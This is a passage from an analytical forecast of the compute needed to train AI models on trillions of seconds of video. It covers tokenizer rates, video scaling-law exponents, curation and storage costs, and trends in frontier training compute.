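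The lowest documented rate for video at its full frame rate comes from FDM-1, a model that operates computers. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* introduced it in February 2026. The company trained it on part of a collection of 11 million hours of screen recordings. Its encoder fits 1 hour 40 minutes of video at 30 frames a second into 1 million tokens, or about 167 tokens a second and between five and six a frame. The company also lists 20 minutes for 200,000 tokens, which is the same rate, and 3.5 minutes for 32,000, which is about 152 a second.

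Standard Intelligence says that vision-language models need a million tokens for a minute of such video, or about 17,000 a second. It also says that its encoder is 50 times more efficient than the previous best and 100 times more efficient than OpenAI's. It estimated the figures for GPT and Gemini from their documentation. The comparison is fair only if the other models process every frame. At 30 frames a second, Gemini's 258 tokens a frame would come to 7,740 a second, 46 times FDM-1's rate. At its default of one frame a second, Gemini uses 258 tokens a second, 1.5 times FDM-1's rate.

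All the figures for FDM-1 come from its developer, Standard Intelligence, and concern screen recordings. Much of a screen stays the same from one frame to the next, which rarely happens in footage from a hand-held camera. But an encoder for screens has to keep small text legible, which an encoder for street scenes may not need to do. Standard Intelligence tested the encoder on tasks such as transcribing text and inferring which key the user had pressed. It also fine-tuned FDM-1 to steer a car with less than an hour of driving data, and the model began with 50 per cent accuracy in choosing between left, right and no action. That is some evidence that the representation carries over to real scenes, but the test is narrow. FDM-1 also predicts only actions, so its results don't show that a model could learn from 167 tokens a second how a scene will unfold.

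*OneVision-Encoder* (2026) borrows from ordinary video compression, which stores an occasional complete frame and then mostly the changes. The encoder keeps all 256 patches of each complete frame and, from the frames between, only the patches with the most movement or unexpected change. It fits 64 frames into 2,048 tokens, as many as eight complete frames would take. With the same number of tokens, it was 17.1 and 8.1 per cent more accurate than two leading image encoders, SigLIP2 and DINOv3, on a benchmark of competitive dives, which differ mainly in how the diver moves.

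The table compares the rates. An asterisk marks an assumed frame rate, used where developers report tokens per clip or per block.

| System | Date | Resolution | Frames per second | Tokens per second | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 8 × 8 × 8, as in the 9,000-trillion claim | January 2025 | 1920 × 1080 | 30* | 121,500 | 31.0 decibels, FVD 44 (discrete version) |
| Cosmos 8 × 16 × 16 | January 2025 | 1280 × 720 | 24* | 10,800 | 28.9 decibels, FVD 113 |
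| InfoTok | December 2025 | 256 × 256 | 24* | 5,000 | 30.1 decibels, FVD 49 |
| LTX-VAE | 2024 | 1280 × 720 | 24* | 2,700 | Larger errors than an image tokenizer, but plausible to the eye |
| OneVision-Encoder | February 2026 | About 224 × 224 | 24* | 770 | Better at recognising dives than encoders with equal budgets |
| Keep-or-Drop | August 2026 | 256 × 256 | 24* | 550 | Collapses below seven tokens per clip |
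| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Varies | 1 | 258 | Does not rebuild video |
| FDM-1 | February 2026 | Screen recordings | 30 | 167 | Text stays legible, according to the developer |
| VideoFlexTok | April 2026 | 256 × 256 | 8 | 67 | Coherent 10-second sample video |

The quality scores come from different test videos at different resolutions, so they don't rank the systems.

### What the low rates leave out

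A developer can cut the worked example's 10,800 tokens a second to about 200 in three steps. Reducing the picture from 1280 × 720 to 256 × 256 pixels shrinks the grid from 80 × 45 positions to 16 × 16, a factor of 14. Using 8 frames a second instead of 24 cuts the count by another factor of 3, to 256 tokens a second. An adaptive tokenizer as good as Ye and colleagues' would remove about a fifth of those, leaving 205. The first two steps save a factor of 42 by discarding pixels and frames, while the adaptive tokenizer fits the same video into fewer tokens.

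Fewer frames mean less information about motion. A ball dropped from one metre takes 0.45 seconds to land. At 24 frames a second, the fall spans about eleven frames. At 8, it spans three or four, just enough to show that the ball is accelerating. At one frame a second, the whole fall usually happens between two frames. A model trained at that rate could learn that dropped things end up on the floor, but its data would show very little of how they fall.

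Merging frames loses less information than skipping them because a token can encode how its block changed over eight frames. *MTC-VAE* (2026) reports that strong compression in time preserves quality for slow, smooth motion and for segments that ordinary video compression also shrinks easily. Collisions, splashes and quick hand movements are likely to lose more detail, but they are among the most informative events for a model learning physics.

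Lower resolution removes small details. A ball 20 pixels wide in a 720-pixel-high picture is about 7 pixels wide when the picture is reduced to 256 pixels high. A thin rope, the contact between fingers and a tool, or the reading on a dial may disappear altogether. Distant objects are also lost, along with some of the evidence about depth.

A tokenizer can also drop detail without changing the resolution or the frame rate. *TurboVSR* notes that LTX-VAE reconstructs video with larger errors but generates enough plausible detail to look acceptable. This is fine for entertainment, but a model learning physics never receives the real detail, and the generated detail is only as reliable as the decoder that produced it.

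*VideoFlexTok* provides the best evidence that low token rates could be enough. Its first tokens keep objects, layout and motion but drop colour and fine detail, which is roughly what a developer interested in physics would choose. A generator trained on these tokens matched one trained on a grid of tokens while using about a tenth of the compute. But with longer training, generators using one to four tokens per step stopped getting better at matching the video to its intended content, while those using 64 to 256 kept improving. The largest model tested had 5.2 billion parameters, and a frontier model would probably stop improving sooner with so few tokens and benefit more from a detailed representation.

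Using more tokens helps less if the tokenizer cannot capture fine detail. *DeltaRAE* (2026) builds its tokens on DINOv2, an existing network for recognising the content of images. Going from 736 to 1,216 tokens per clip raised its PSNR only from 22.6 to 22.8 decibels.

A tokenizer that reconstructs video more accurately doesn't always produce better tokens for training. *VideoFlexTok* compared a flat list of tokens with one that follows the order of time. The flat list reconstructed videos better, with an FVD of 49 against 70 (lower is better), but a generator trained on it produced worse videos, at 352 against 288.

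### How fast tokenizers improve

A yearly gain is the factor by which the number of tokens needed for the same video at the same quality falls each year. Few comparisons hold both the video and the quality fixed. Token counts for the common test clip of 16 frames at 128 × 128 pixels have dropped. *Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation* (2025) reported strong results with 1,024 and 512 tokens, and *TrackTok* uses between 32 and 256. But without matched quality, a lower count may only mean that the tokenizer discards more of the video.

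The best comparison is between the Cosmos grid of January 2025 and Ye and colleagues' adaptive version of December 2025, which have the same architecture and were tested on the same videos at the same resolution. The adaptive version uses 81 per cent as much data as the Cosmos grid, with nearly the same quality scores. That is an improvement by a factor of 1.23 in eleven months, or about 1.25 a year.

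Other comparisons give higher numbers but are weaker evidence. Ye and colleagues also needed 2.3 times fewer tokens than ElasticTok, an adaptive tokenizer from 2024, for similar quality. That is an improvement by a factor of at most 2.3 a year, but ElasticTok was a weak baseline, since the fixed Cosmos grid did better in the same tests.

*Learning Adaptive and Temporally Causal Video Tokenization in a 1D Latent Space* (2025) reports that adaptive allocation cut the number of tokens by a factor of 1.8 compared with a fixed version of the same tokenizer. The same team built both versions, so the factor measures the technique's contribution, not a year of progress in the field.

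The steepest apparent gain is from *LARP* in October 2024 to *VideoFlexTok* in April 2026, when the count for small clips fell from 1,024 tokens to 160. That is a factor of 6.4 in eighteen months, or 3.4 a year. FVD worsened slightly, from 42 to 49. A decoder can score well on FVD by inventing plausible detail, and *VideoFlexTok* relies on a large generative decoder, so some of the gain comes from discarding detail whose loss FVD doesn't penalise.

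There are reasons to expect smaller savings than any of these figures in the long run. Adaptive allocation is largely a one-time saving, because a tokenizer that already gives each scene the tokens it needs can't save by the same method again. Shannon's source coding theorem, which Ye and colleagues build on, also implies that a tokenizer with a given dictionary can't reconstruct videos perfectly with fewer tokens on average than their information requires. Lossy tokenizers can use fewer, but only by giving up detail.

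Developers may also use better tokenizers to improve quality instead of reducing the number of tokens. When NVIDIA trained its 4 × 8 × 8 tokenizer on clips of 49 frames instead of 17, PSNR rose from 32.0 to 35.7 decibels and the number of tokens stayed the same.

Gains could still come faster if developers make each token wider, as LTX-VAE does, or find that models learn just as much without most of the visual detail. A reasonable range is a factor of 1 to 2 a year, with 1.25 as the central value. This excludes training methods that skip some of the tokens, which save compute after tokenization.

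### Low, central and high values

The low rate, 70 tokens a second, is close to what *VideoFlexTok* uses for small pictures at 8 frames a second. The calculation that gave 205 and FDM-1's rate of 167 support the central rate of 200, although FDM-1's figure comes from an unusual kind of video.

For the high rate, suppose the developer keeps 854 × 480 pixels and 12 frames a second. Using one token for each block of 16 × 16 pixels across 8 frames gives about 2,400 tokens a second, and an adaptive tokenizer cuts that to roughly 1,900. A developer of a video generator might well use 10,800 tokens a second, but that rate would be hard to justify across trillions of seconds of mostly ordinary footage for a general-purpose model that also has to learn from text.

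| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, late 2026 | 70 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Tokens in 5 trillion seconds | 3.5e14 | 1e15 | 1e16 |

With no yearly gain, the central rate would stay at 200 tokens a second. A gain of 1.25 times a year would lower it to about 100 between late 2026 and the start of 2030, and a gain of 2 times a year would lower it to about 21, close to the 22 that Epoch AI assumed. The low rate already depends on a decoder that fills in missing detail, so it should not be combined with the fast gain. Together they would give about 7 tokens a second in 2030, not much more than a transcript.

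These rates cover only the picture. Epoch AI estimated that compressed audio takes under 100 tokens a second, so including it could raise the central rate by up to half but would barely change the high rate.

The rates also leave out the computation needed to run the tokenizer. The fastest Cosmos video tokenizer took 35 milliseconds per 720p frame on one A100, the chip that preceded the H100. At that speed, tokenizing 5 trillion seconds of video at 24 frames a second would take about 130,000 chip-years, or less if the 35 milliseconds includes decoding, which training does not require. At 256 × 256 pixels and 8 frames a second, it would take about 3,000 chip-years if the time is proportional to the number of pixels. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that any delay in the tokenizer directly slows training, because the system tokenizes the video as it trains. A developer who makes several passes over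 the video can store the tokens to avoid repeating this work.

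## How much compute training on the video would take

The compute needed to train on the example's 1e15 tokens depends mainly on the size of the model. With a defensible model size, one pass over the tokens would take between about 1e27 and 1e30 FLOP. Experiments on video narrow this range only a little, because the largest used around a millionth of the compute at the low end of the range.

### Three rules for the size of the model

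Under the *fixed-size rule*, the developer chooses the model's size for other reasons, such as the cost of running it after training, and then adds the video. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs 6 × 2e11 × 1e15 = 1.2e27 FLOP. Each additional token requires the same 1.2e12 FLOP, so compute rises in proportion to the amount of video.

Under the *video-scaled rule*, the developer sizes the model for the video alone, with one parameter for every 20 tokens. This ratio is compute-optimal, and training takes 0.3 × tokens² FLOP. The resulting model has 50 trillion parameters and takes 3e29 FLOP to train. Compute grows with the square of the number of tokens because more video calls for a larger model, which needs more compute for every token, including those already in the dataset.

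Under the *shared-run rule*, one model learns from text and video together, and its size follows the whole run. Every token costs 6 × active parameters, whether it comes from text or video, so the video's share of the compute equals its share of the tokens. The run therefore contains (video tokens ÷ budget share) tokens in all. Putting that total into the compute-optimal formula gives

required frontier run = 0.3 × (video tokens ÷ budget share)²

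If video gets a quarter of the budget, the run has 4e15 tokens, 200 trillion parameters and 4.8e30 FLOP. A quarter of that compute, 1.2e30 FLOP, goes to the video. This is four times as much as under the video-scaled rule, because the other data makes the model larger and the video has to pass through that larger model. Halving video's share of the budget quadruples the total compute required under this rule, but only doubles it if model size is fixed or depends on the video alone.

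The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense text models. A sparse model may do best with more tokens per active parameter, and 60 is a convenient assumption to test. It lowers the coefficient from 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 to 6 ÷ 60 = 0.1, so the two quadratic rules need a third as much compute, while the fixed-size figure does not change.

| Model-size rule | Active parameters | Compute spent on the video (FLOP) | Frontier run needed if video gets a quarter (FLOP) |
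|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 200 billion | 1.2e27 | 4.8e27 |
| Video-scaled, 20 tokens per parameter | 50 trillion | 3e29 | 1.2e30 |
| Video-scaled, 60 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 1e29 | 4e29 |
| Shared run, 20 tokens per parameter | 200 trillion | 1.2e30 | 4.8e30 |
| Shared run, 60 tokens per parameter | 67 trillion | 4e29 | 1.6e30 |

When a separate video model gets part of the budget, dividing 3e29 by its share gives the correct size of the frontier run. For a joint model of compute-optimal size, the same division gives a figure four times too small when the share is a quarter.

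The shared-run rule also requires enough other data to fill the rest of the run. If video is a quarter of the tokens, the developer needs 3 quadrillion tokens of other data, six times Epoch AI's estimate of 500 trillion tokens for all the text on the indexed web. Training once on all of that text along with the video would take 6.75e29 FLOP, and video would be two-thirds of the tokens. If video is a tenth of the tokens, the formula gives 3e31 FLOP, but the developer could fill such a run only by repeating the text many times or generating a great deal of new data.

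Uncertainty about the token rate also matters much more under the quadratic rules. As the rate rises from 70 to 2,000 tokens a second, the fixed-size estimate grows from 4.2e26 to 1.2e28 FLOP, a factor of 29, while the video-scaled estimate grows from 3.7e28 to 3e31 FLOP, a factor of about 800.

### What scaling experiments on video have found

The compute-optimal formula squares the number of tokens because Hoffmann and colleagues found that, for text, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Video could differ. In a typical scaling study, researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute, note which size has the lowest *loss* (prediction error), and repeat this with larger budgets. They then fit a power law in which the best number of tokens grows as compute^b and the best model size as compute^(1 − b), so the compute needed grows as tokens^(1/b). If b is 0.5,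 doubling the tokens quadruples the compute. The higher b is, the less compute it takes to train on a large stock of video.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) published the earliest fit for video in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They used about 100 hours of web video in 700,000 very short clips and shrank each frame to 64 × 64 pixels and 256 tokens. They then trained transformers to predict the next token across 16 frames. The best model size grew as compute^0.71, so b = 0.29. Images, text and mathematics problems gave similar exponents.

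Extending Henighan and colleagues' formula to 1e15 tokens gives 7e34 FLOP and a model of about 1e19 parameters. These figures are too unreliable for planning. The extrapolation uses about 350,000 times as many tokens as the whole video dataset contains, and the method resembles the one that led Kaplan and colleagues to favor very large text models, a conclusion Hoffmann and colleagues later overturned. Henighan and colleagues also cautioned that they had not yet trained models in the range where their formula calls for far fewer tokens than parameters.

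Later work on video has mostly covered special cases. According to *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026), one study of video diffusion models began with pretrained networks, which may distort the measured scaling. Pearce and colleagues fitted scaling laws for world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions, but only in video games. Another team fitted them for models that predict the next token in driving video.

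Besnier and colleagues trained diffusion models from scratch on 5,500 hours of driving footage. A diffusion model learns by recovering the original video from a version with added noise. The team trained models of 11 sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, in more than 200 runs on 2.5-second clips. In each fitted law, the loss approaches a floor, and the amount above the floor shrinks as a power of scale. The exponent was 0.21 for model size, about 0.74 for the number of clips processed, and 0.154 for compute.

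The steep exponent for clips means that a model of a given size gets most of the benefit of more video quickly and then levels off near its own floor, so a developer gains little by processing more video without also using a larger model. If the effects of size and clips simply add, the two exponents imply that the best model size grows as compute^0.78 and the number of clips as compute^0.22. The same assumption predicts an exponent of 0.165 for compute, close to the fitted 0.154, so the assumption is a fair approximation. With b = 0.22, doubling the video would take 22 times the compute.

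The team then tested its laws on a model of 9 billion parameters, using about 1.4e21 FLOP. It predicted a loss of 0.0753 and got 0.0781, an error of 3.6 per cent. That percentage understates the miss, because most of the loss is a floor that scaling can't reduce. The 1.1-billion model had reached 0.0828, so the larger model delivered less than two-thirds of the predicted improvement, even with slightly more training. The team attributes the shortfall to a lower learning rate, which it needed to keep the larger model stable. The larger model had about eight times as many parameters as the smaller one, but the fixed-size figure of 1.2e27 FLOP is more than 800,000 times the compute used in this run.

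### Joint training on text and pictures

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to a shared run. The team, from Meta and New York University, trained single models from scratch on text, captioned images and video, using next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images and video. With up to 1e21 FLOP of compute, they found b = 0.53 for text and 0.63 for vision in dense models. In sparse models with 16 times as many experts (specialised subnetworks) as each token uses, b was 0.59 for text and 0.64 for vision.

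This result undermines the shared-run rule's assumption that one ratio of tokens to parameters suits all the data. In a dense model, the best amount of visual data relative to text grows 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold by 1 trillion. With a single ratio, a developer would have to undertrain on vision or overtrain on text. The gap is smaller in sparse models, mainly because the best number of text tokens per active parameter also rises. That is a reason to test a ratio such as 60, but the exponents describe only how the ratio changes with scale, so they can't confirm any particular value.

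If 20 tokens per parameter is right for vision at 1e21 FLOP and b = 0.63 from there on, training on 1e15 tokens would need about 5e27 FLOP and a model of around 900 billion parameters. That compute is a sixtieth of the video-scaled figure and only about four times the fixed-size one. But the extrapolation covers more than six orders of magnitude of compute, and the evidence is only partly about video. The models saw video at one frame a second, and the team measured visual loss on still images.

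Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained sparse models on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents, with no video. For the image-and-text data, b was 0.31 when there were 10 such tokens for every 100 of text, and 0.38 when there were 30. For text, it was about 0.35. With the same starting point of 20 tokens per parameter at 1e21 FLOP, b = 0.38 gives more than 1e32 FLOP for the example, about 30,000 times the figure from Tong and colleagues' exponent.

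Visual data can't explain all of this disagreement, because the two teams' sparse models also gave very different exponents for text. Some of it probably comes from how the exponents were fitted. *More Than Seeing* (2026), another study of joint training, found that the best model size for text grew as compute^0.649 with images in the mixture and compute^0.645 with their content removed. Fitting the same runs a different way gave an exponent of 0.578 in both cases, a much larger change than removing the images' content made.

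| Experiment | Training data | Largest scale | b, the exponent for tokens | Growth in compute when tokens double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text | 3e21 FLOP in fixed-compute runs | About 0.5 | 4 times |
| Henighan and colleagues | Video at 64 × 64 pixels | 100 hours of video | 0.29 | 11 times |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Text, images, video | 1e21 FLOP | 0.63 for vision | 3 times |
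| Tong and colleagues, sparse | Text, images, video | 1e21 FLOP | 0.64 for vision | 3 times |
| Wu and colleagues | Text and images | 75 billion image-and-text tokens | 0.31 to 0.38 | 9 to 6 times |
| Besnier and colleagues | Driving video | 1.4e21 FLOP | 0.22, derived from two fits | 22 times |

These exponents are too far apart to show which model-size rule is right. The square law falls within their range, so it is a reasonable middle assumption for a compute-optimal model, but measurements on video haven't established it.

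Commercial considerations favour the fixed-size rule. Running a model of 50 trillion active parameters would cost about 250 times as much per token as running one of 200 billion, which would be too expensive for most uses. But the fixed-size rule gives the 200-billion model 5,000 tokens per parameter, more than twelve times the ratio in recent open-weight models. The driving experiments suggest that a model this small for its data might be learning very little by the last trillion seconds of video. In those experiments, the 9-billion model reached the fitted floor of the 1.1-billion model after only 12 million clips, a level that the smaller model would have needed over ten times as much training to approach. A developer who noticed this would probably choose a model of a few trillion parameters. At 400 tokens per parameter, the pass would take 1.5e28 FLOP, about midway between the fixed-size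 and video-scaled figures on a logarithmic scale.

Joint training may also offset part of the compute that visual data adds. When Wu and colleagues added 30 image-and-text tokens for every 100 of text, compute rose by 30 per cent, but matching the loss of a text-only model took only about 17 per cent more compute. Tong and colleagues trained a model on 520 billion tokens of text and as many of video, and it predicted held-out web text slightly better than a model trained on the text alone. If video helps with text at frontier scale, a developer could justify giving video a larger share of the budget.

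### Attention over long clips

The rule of 6 leaves out attention, which adds a fraction of roughly sequence length ÷ (12 × model width) to a dense model's compute. For a 200-billion-parameter model with a width of 16,384, at 200 tokens a second, attention adds 6 per cent for one-minute clips and 63 per cent for a YouTube video of average length. An hour-long video would take 4.7 times as much compute as the rule gives. At 2,000 tokens a second, attention adds 61 per cent even for one-minute clips.

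Attention takes a larger share of compute in small models because they are narrower. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, counted it explicitly in models of up to 2.1 billion parameters because it was already a noticeable part of the compute at 2,048 tokens. Its share is also larger in a sparse model than in a dense one of the same width and depth, since the sparse model has fewer active parameters but the same attention.

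Developers have several ways to limit this compute. Henighan and colleagues let each token attend only to nearby tokens and to others at regular intervals. Besnier and colleagues computed attention within frames separately from attention across time. Training on one-minute clips is simpler, though a model trained that way can't learn how the end of a long video depends on its beginning. A correction of 6 per cent is too small to include in the central estimate.

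### Diffusion against next-token training

Most leading video generators use diffusion, which could need more training than next-token prediction to reach the same quality. The best measurements of this difference come from text. A diffusion language model learns to restore hidden tokens in a passage. The accepted view was that such a model needs about 16 times the compute of a next-token model to predict text equally well. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to check this.

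With the usual way of scoring diffusion models, they found a factor of 17.8 at 1e20 FLOP. That method gives only an upper bound on the loss, averaged over random orders of filling in the tokens. Scoring the same models exactly, in the order they actually fill in tokens, cut the factor to 12.8. They then tried models that work through the text in blocks and use diffusion only within each block. One part of the network handles the finished text and another handles the block in progress. The factor fell to 7.8 with blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 with blocks of 8, and 3.0 with blocks of 4.

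These factors compare models of equal quality, not the compute needed for one pass over the data. One pass of ordinary diffusion training takes about as much compute per token as next-token training, so the example still takes 1.2e27 FLOP under the fixed-size rule. Some block designs double the compute because they process both a clean and a noisy copy of the data. A multiplier of 3 to 18 applies only if the forecaster requires the diffusion model to learn as much as a next-token model would from the same video. The total would then be 3.6e27 to 2.1e28 FLOP.

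The comparison with text is loose because the text models hide whole tokens, whereas video diffusion usually adds noise to continuous numbers, so the penalty found in the experiment may not be the same for video. Affordability here means being able to pay for one complete pass through the video, so the central case needs no multiplier for diffusion.

### Methods that skip most of the tokens

A model may not need to process every part of a video to learn from it. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learns to predict an abstract representation of hidden parts of a clip rather than their pixels. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this approach. It discards 95 per cent of the patches in each clip at random and trains a single network to give similar representations to a full view and several cropped views, whereas V-JEPA 2 also needs a second copy of the encoder and a separate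 predictor, which use compute during training.

Trained on the same data for the same number of passes, *LeVJEPA* matched or beat V-JEPA 2 at recognising objects in images. It used 20.8 times less compute for the smallest of three standard encoder sizes, 7.6 times less for the middle one and 5.6 times less for the largest. Since the advantage shrinks as the model grows, 5.6 is a better guide than 20.8, and even 5.6 may be too high for a frontier model.

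Training on one in twenty patches instead of all of them raised object recognition accuracy from 33.9 to 47.6 per cent. Motion is harder to learn this way, because random patches from different frames seldom show the same object moving. Accuracy on a test of recognising actions from their movement fell once the method discarded more than 30 per cent of the patches, although longer training recovered much of the loss. With equal total compute, *LeVJEPA* scored 40.4 per cent on that test, against 42.5 for V-JEPA 2 and 43.6 for VideoMAEv2.

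Dividing the example's compute by 5.6 would also be a mistake because much of that saving duplicates what the video tokenizer has already done. *LeVJEPA* starts with 196 patches per frame but processes only about 17, after discarding 95 per cent of them and adding four cropped views. At 8 frames a second, that is 136 patches a second, not far below the 200 tokens a second that the example already assumes. Kuhn and colleagues also made 240 passes through their data, so the encoder processed the equivalent of about 21 full passes.

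*TT-VidT* (Yeh, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller saving. Its encoder describes the first frame of a clip in detail and summarises the movement in each later frame with 8 additional tokens. It uses 55 per cent less compute than VideoMAE or V-JEPA 2, a factor of 2.2, and did better than both on four tests that depend on motion. The saving covers only the encoder, which started from an existing image network, and the experiments used 1.7 million clips.

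Both methods produce encoders that recognise what happens in a video, not general models that can continue a scene or combine video with text, so their compute savings belong in an optimistic case. A forecaster who uses these savings should start from the number of patches in the original video and leave out the tokenizer's compression.

### Repeated passes

The three rules assume one pass through fresh data, as the standard scaling laws do. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) argues that text training is moving away from this assumption, because developers have more compute than they can use on new text and are training on repeated or paraphrased material. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the number of unique tokens from the number of tokens processed, which is unique tokens multiplied by passes. Earlier work on text found that each further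 repetition helps less than the one before.

A second pass through the example doubles the fixed-size figure to 2.4e27 FLOP. Under the video-scaled rule, two passes take 1.2e30 FLOP if the model's size grows with all the tokens processed, or 6e29 if it grows with only the unique tokens. The lower figure is more sensible, since a model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one, which gives less reason to enlarge it.

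Video models may tolerate repeated training data unusually well. Besnier and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model on 12.5 million clips, counting repeats, drawn from smaller and smaller parts of their collection. When they cut the footage from 5,500 hours to 55, so that the model trained on each clip almost 200 times, the loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. With 5.5 hours and nearly 2,000 passes, the loss rose sharply. The team suggests that diffusion helps because each pass adds different noise, so the model never trains on exactly the same input twice.

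The paper is too generous in calling repetition below about 200 passes harmless. By its own law for model size, making the model about 40 per cent smaller would cause the same rise, from 0.0939 to 0.0980. Driving footage is also already repetitive, and larger models are likely to stop learning from a small collection sooner. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer with limited access to video could benefit from several passes. Ten passes through 0.5 trillion seconds would take as much compute as one pass through 5 trillion, but the developer would have trained on only a tenth as much video.

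### Preparing and storing the video

Before training, the developer has to cut the video into clips, convert them to a common format and remove the bad ones. NVIDIA reports that its NeMo Curator software does this in about 195 seconds of GPU time per hour of video, including writing captions and computing embeddings (numerical summaries that help find similar clips). An older arrangement, which finished each stage for a whole batch before starting the next, took 352 seconds.

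The 5 trillion seconds of video in the example are 1.4 billion hours, so curation would take about 75 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would finish in a month. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $150 million. Training under the fixed-size rule would take about 830 million H100-hours if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, so curation would add 9 per cent to that.

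That calculation counts only the video kept after filtering, but the software has to examine the rest too. If a developer kept 5 trillion seconds out of 12 trillion, the total would rise to about 180 million GPU-hours, or 22 per cent of the training time. Under the video-scaled rule, curation would take a negligible share. The developer could reduce curation time by first rejecting videos based on evidence that takes little compute to check, such as a title or a few frames, and by writing captions only for the clips it keeps.

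NVIDIA's figure does not include encoding the clips into tokens. Encoding 720p video at 24 frames a second takes 130,000 chip-years, or 1.1 billion chip-hours. This is more than the fixed-size training run itself, although the encoding figure is for an older chip. For low-resolution video at 8 frames a second, encoding would add only about 3 per cent, so low resolution saves compute before training as well as during it.

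Storage is cheap by comparison. Standard Intelligence's *How to Rack 30 Petabytes of Storage* describes a cluster the company built in San Francisco to hold 90 million hours of video. The cluster uses 2,400 mostly second-hand hard drives and costs $354,000 a year, including depreciation over three years. The company kept the cost down by accepting that drives would fail, since losing any 5 per cent of the training data hardly matters.

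Scaled up to 1.4 billion hours, the same design would need about 460 petabytes of storage on 37,000 drives and cost $5.5 million a year. By Standard Intelligence's estimates of cloud prices, the same capacity would cost about $50 million a year from Cloudflare and $210 million from Amazon, including the charge for moving data out. The company's figures work out to only a third of a gigabyte per hour of video, or 0.74 megabits a second. At a more comfortable 3 megabits a second, the home-built version would cost about $22 million a year.

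Moving the files is also manageable. One 100-gigabit line, which costs the company $7,500 a month, could carry 460 petabytes in about fourteen months if the platforms allowed it.

The tokens take up far less storage than the video. At 2 bytes each, 1e15 tokens from a fixed dictionary fill 2 petabytes, which would cost about $24,000 a year to store at the same rates. A developer could delete each video after encoding it and keep only the tokens, but would then have to download and encode everything again to use a better tokenizer.

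## How fast the compute of frontier training runs will grow

Most developers of the largest models no longer say how much compute they used for training, so even the figure for the current frontier run is an estimate.

### The largest run so far

The largest training run with a published compute estimate produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5e26 FLOP and that Grok 3's training used almost as much, 4.6e26 FLOP.

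Estimates for other companies' models are often weaker. When Epoch AI knows neither the size of a model nor the hardware behind it, it infers the compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, it gives 6.4e25 FLOP. But Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, from evidence about the hardware, that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Taking the middle of those ranges and assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed gives about 2.7e26 FLOP, roughly four times the benchmark figure.

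There seems to be no published estimate for the largest models of 2026, but the hardware gives a rough idea. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. They were chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each of which performs about 2.5e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis that appeared on a forum in 2025, assumes that a frontier run lasts three and a half months and uses 40 per cent of peak speed. On those assumptions, Astra took

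100,000 chips × 2.5e15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 9.2e6 seconds ≈ 9e26 FLOP

This figure is informal, and the true one could be twice as high if OpenAI trained at 8-bit precision, or several times lower if the run was short or used its chips inefficiently. PC Gamer's article also describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, which can't be right, because at 72 chips a rack they would have held more computing power than all the AI chips operating in the world at the end of 2025.

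A reasonable starting point for the end of 2026 is therefore a round 1e27 FLOP, twice the published figure for Grok 4. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks whether anyone will reach 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Astra may already be close to that level.

A forecaster who instead started from Grok 4 and applied fivefold annual growth would project 5e27 FLOP for the end of 2026. The record has risen more slowly, by a factor of 3.9 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4, and by about 3 a year from GPT-4 to the informal figure for Astra. GPT-4 was unusually large for its time, which lowers both rates. In 2025, OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less compute than the trend of earlier GPT models implied, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts at about 1e27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training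 compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the smaller run to market pressure: OpenAI had found better ways to improve a model after its main training, and scaling them up would have taken too long.

### What fivefold growth consists of

The training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. The trend follows the five largest models at each date, so it is smoother than the record for the single largest run.

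Epoch AI also finds that the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and that hardware price-performance has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year. The product is 5.2, close to the observed growth in compute, so fivefold annual growth already includes the improvement in hardware. Multiplying it by 1.49 again would give growth of 7.5 times a year and make the forecast 24 times too high after eight years.

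These numbers agree partly by luck. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, has costs growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.3. Together these imply that compute grows by a factor of 3.25 a year, but the same report gives 4 to 5. The figures come from different periods and sets of models, so the split between spending and hardware is approximate.

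### How to measure price-performance

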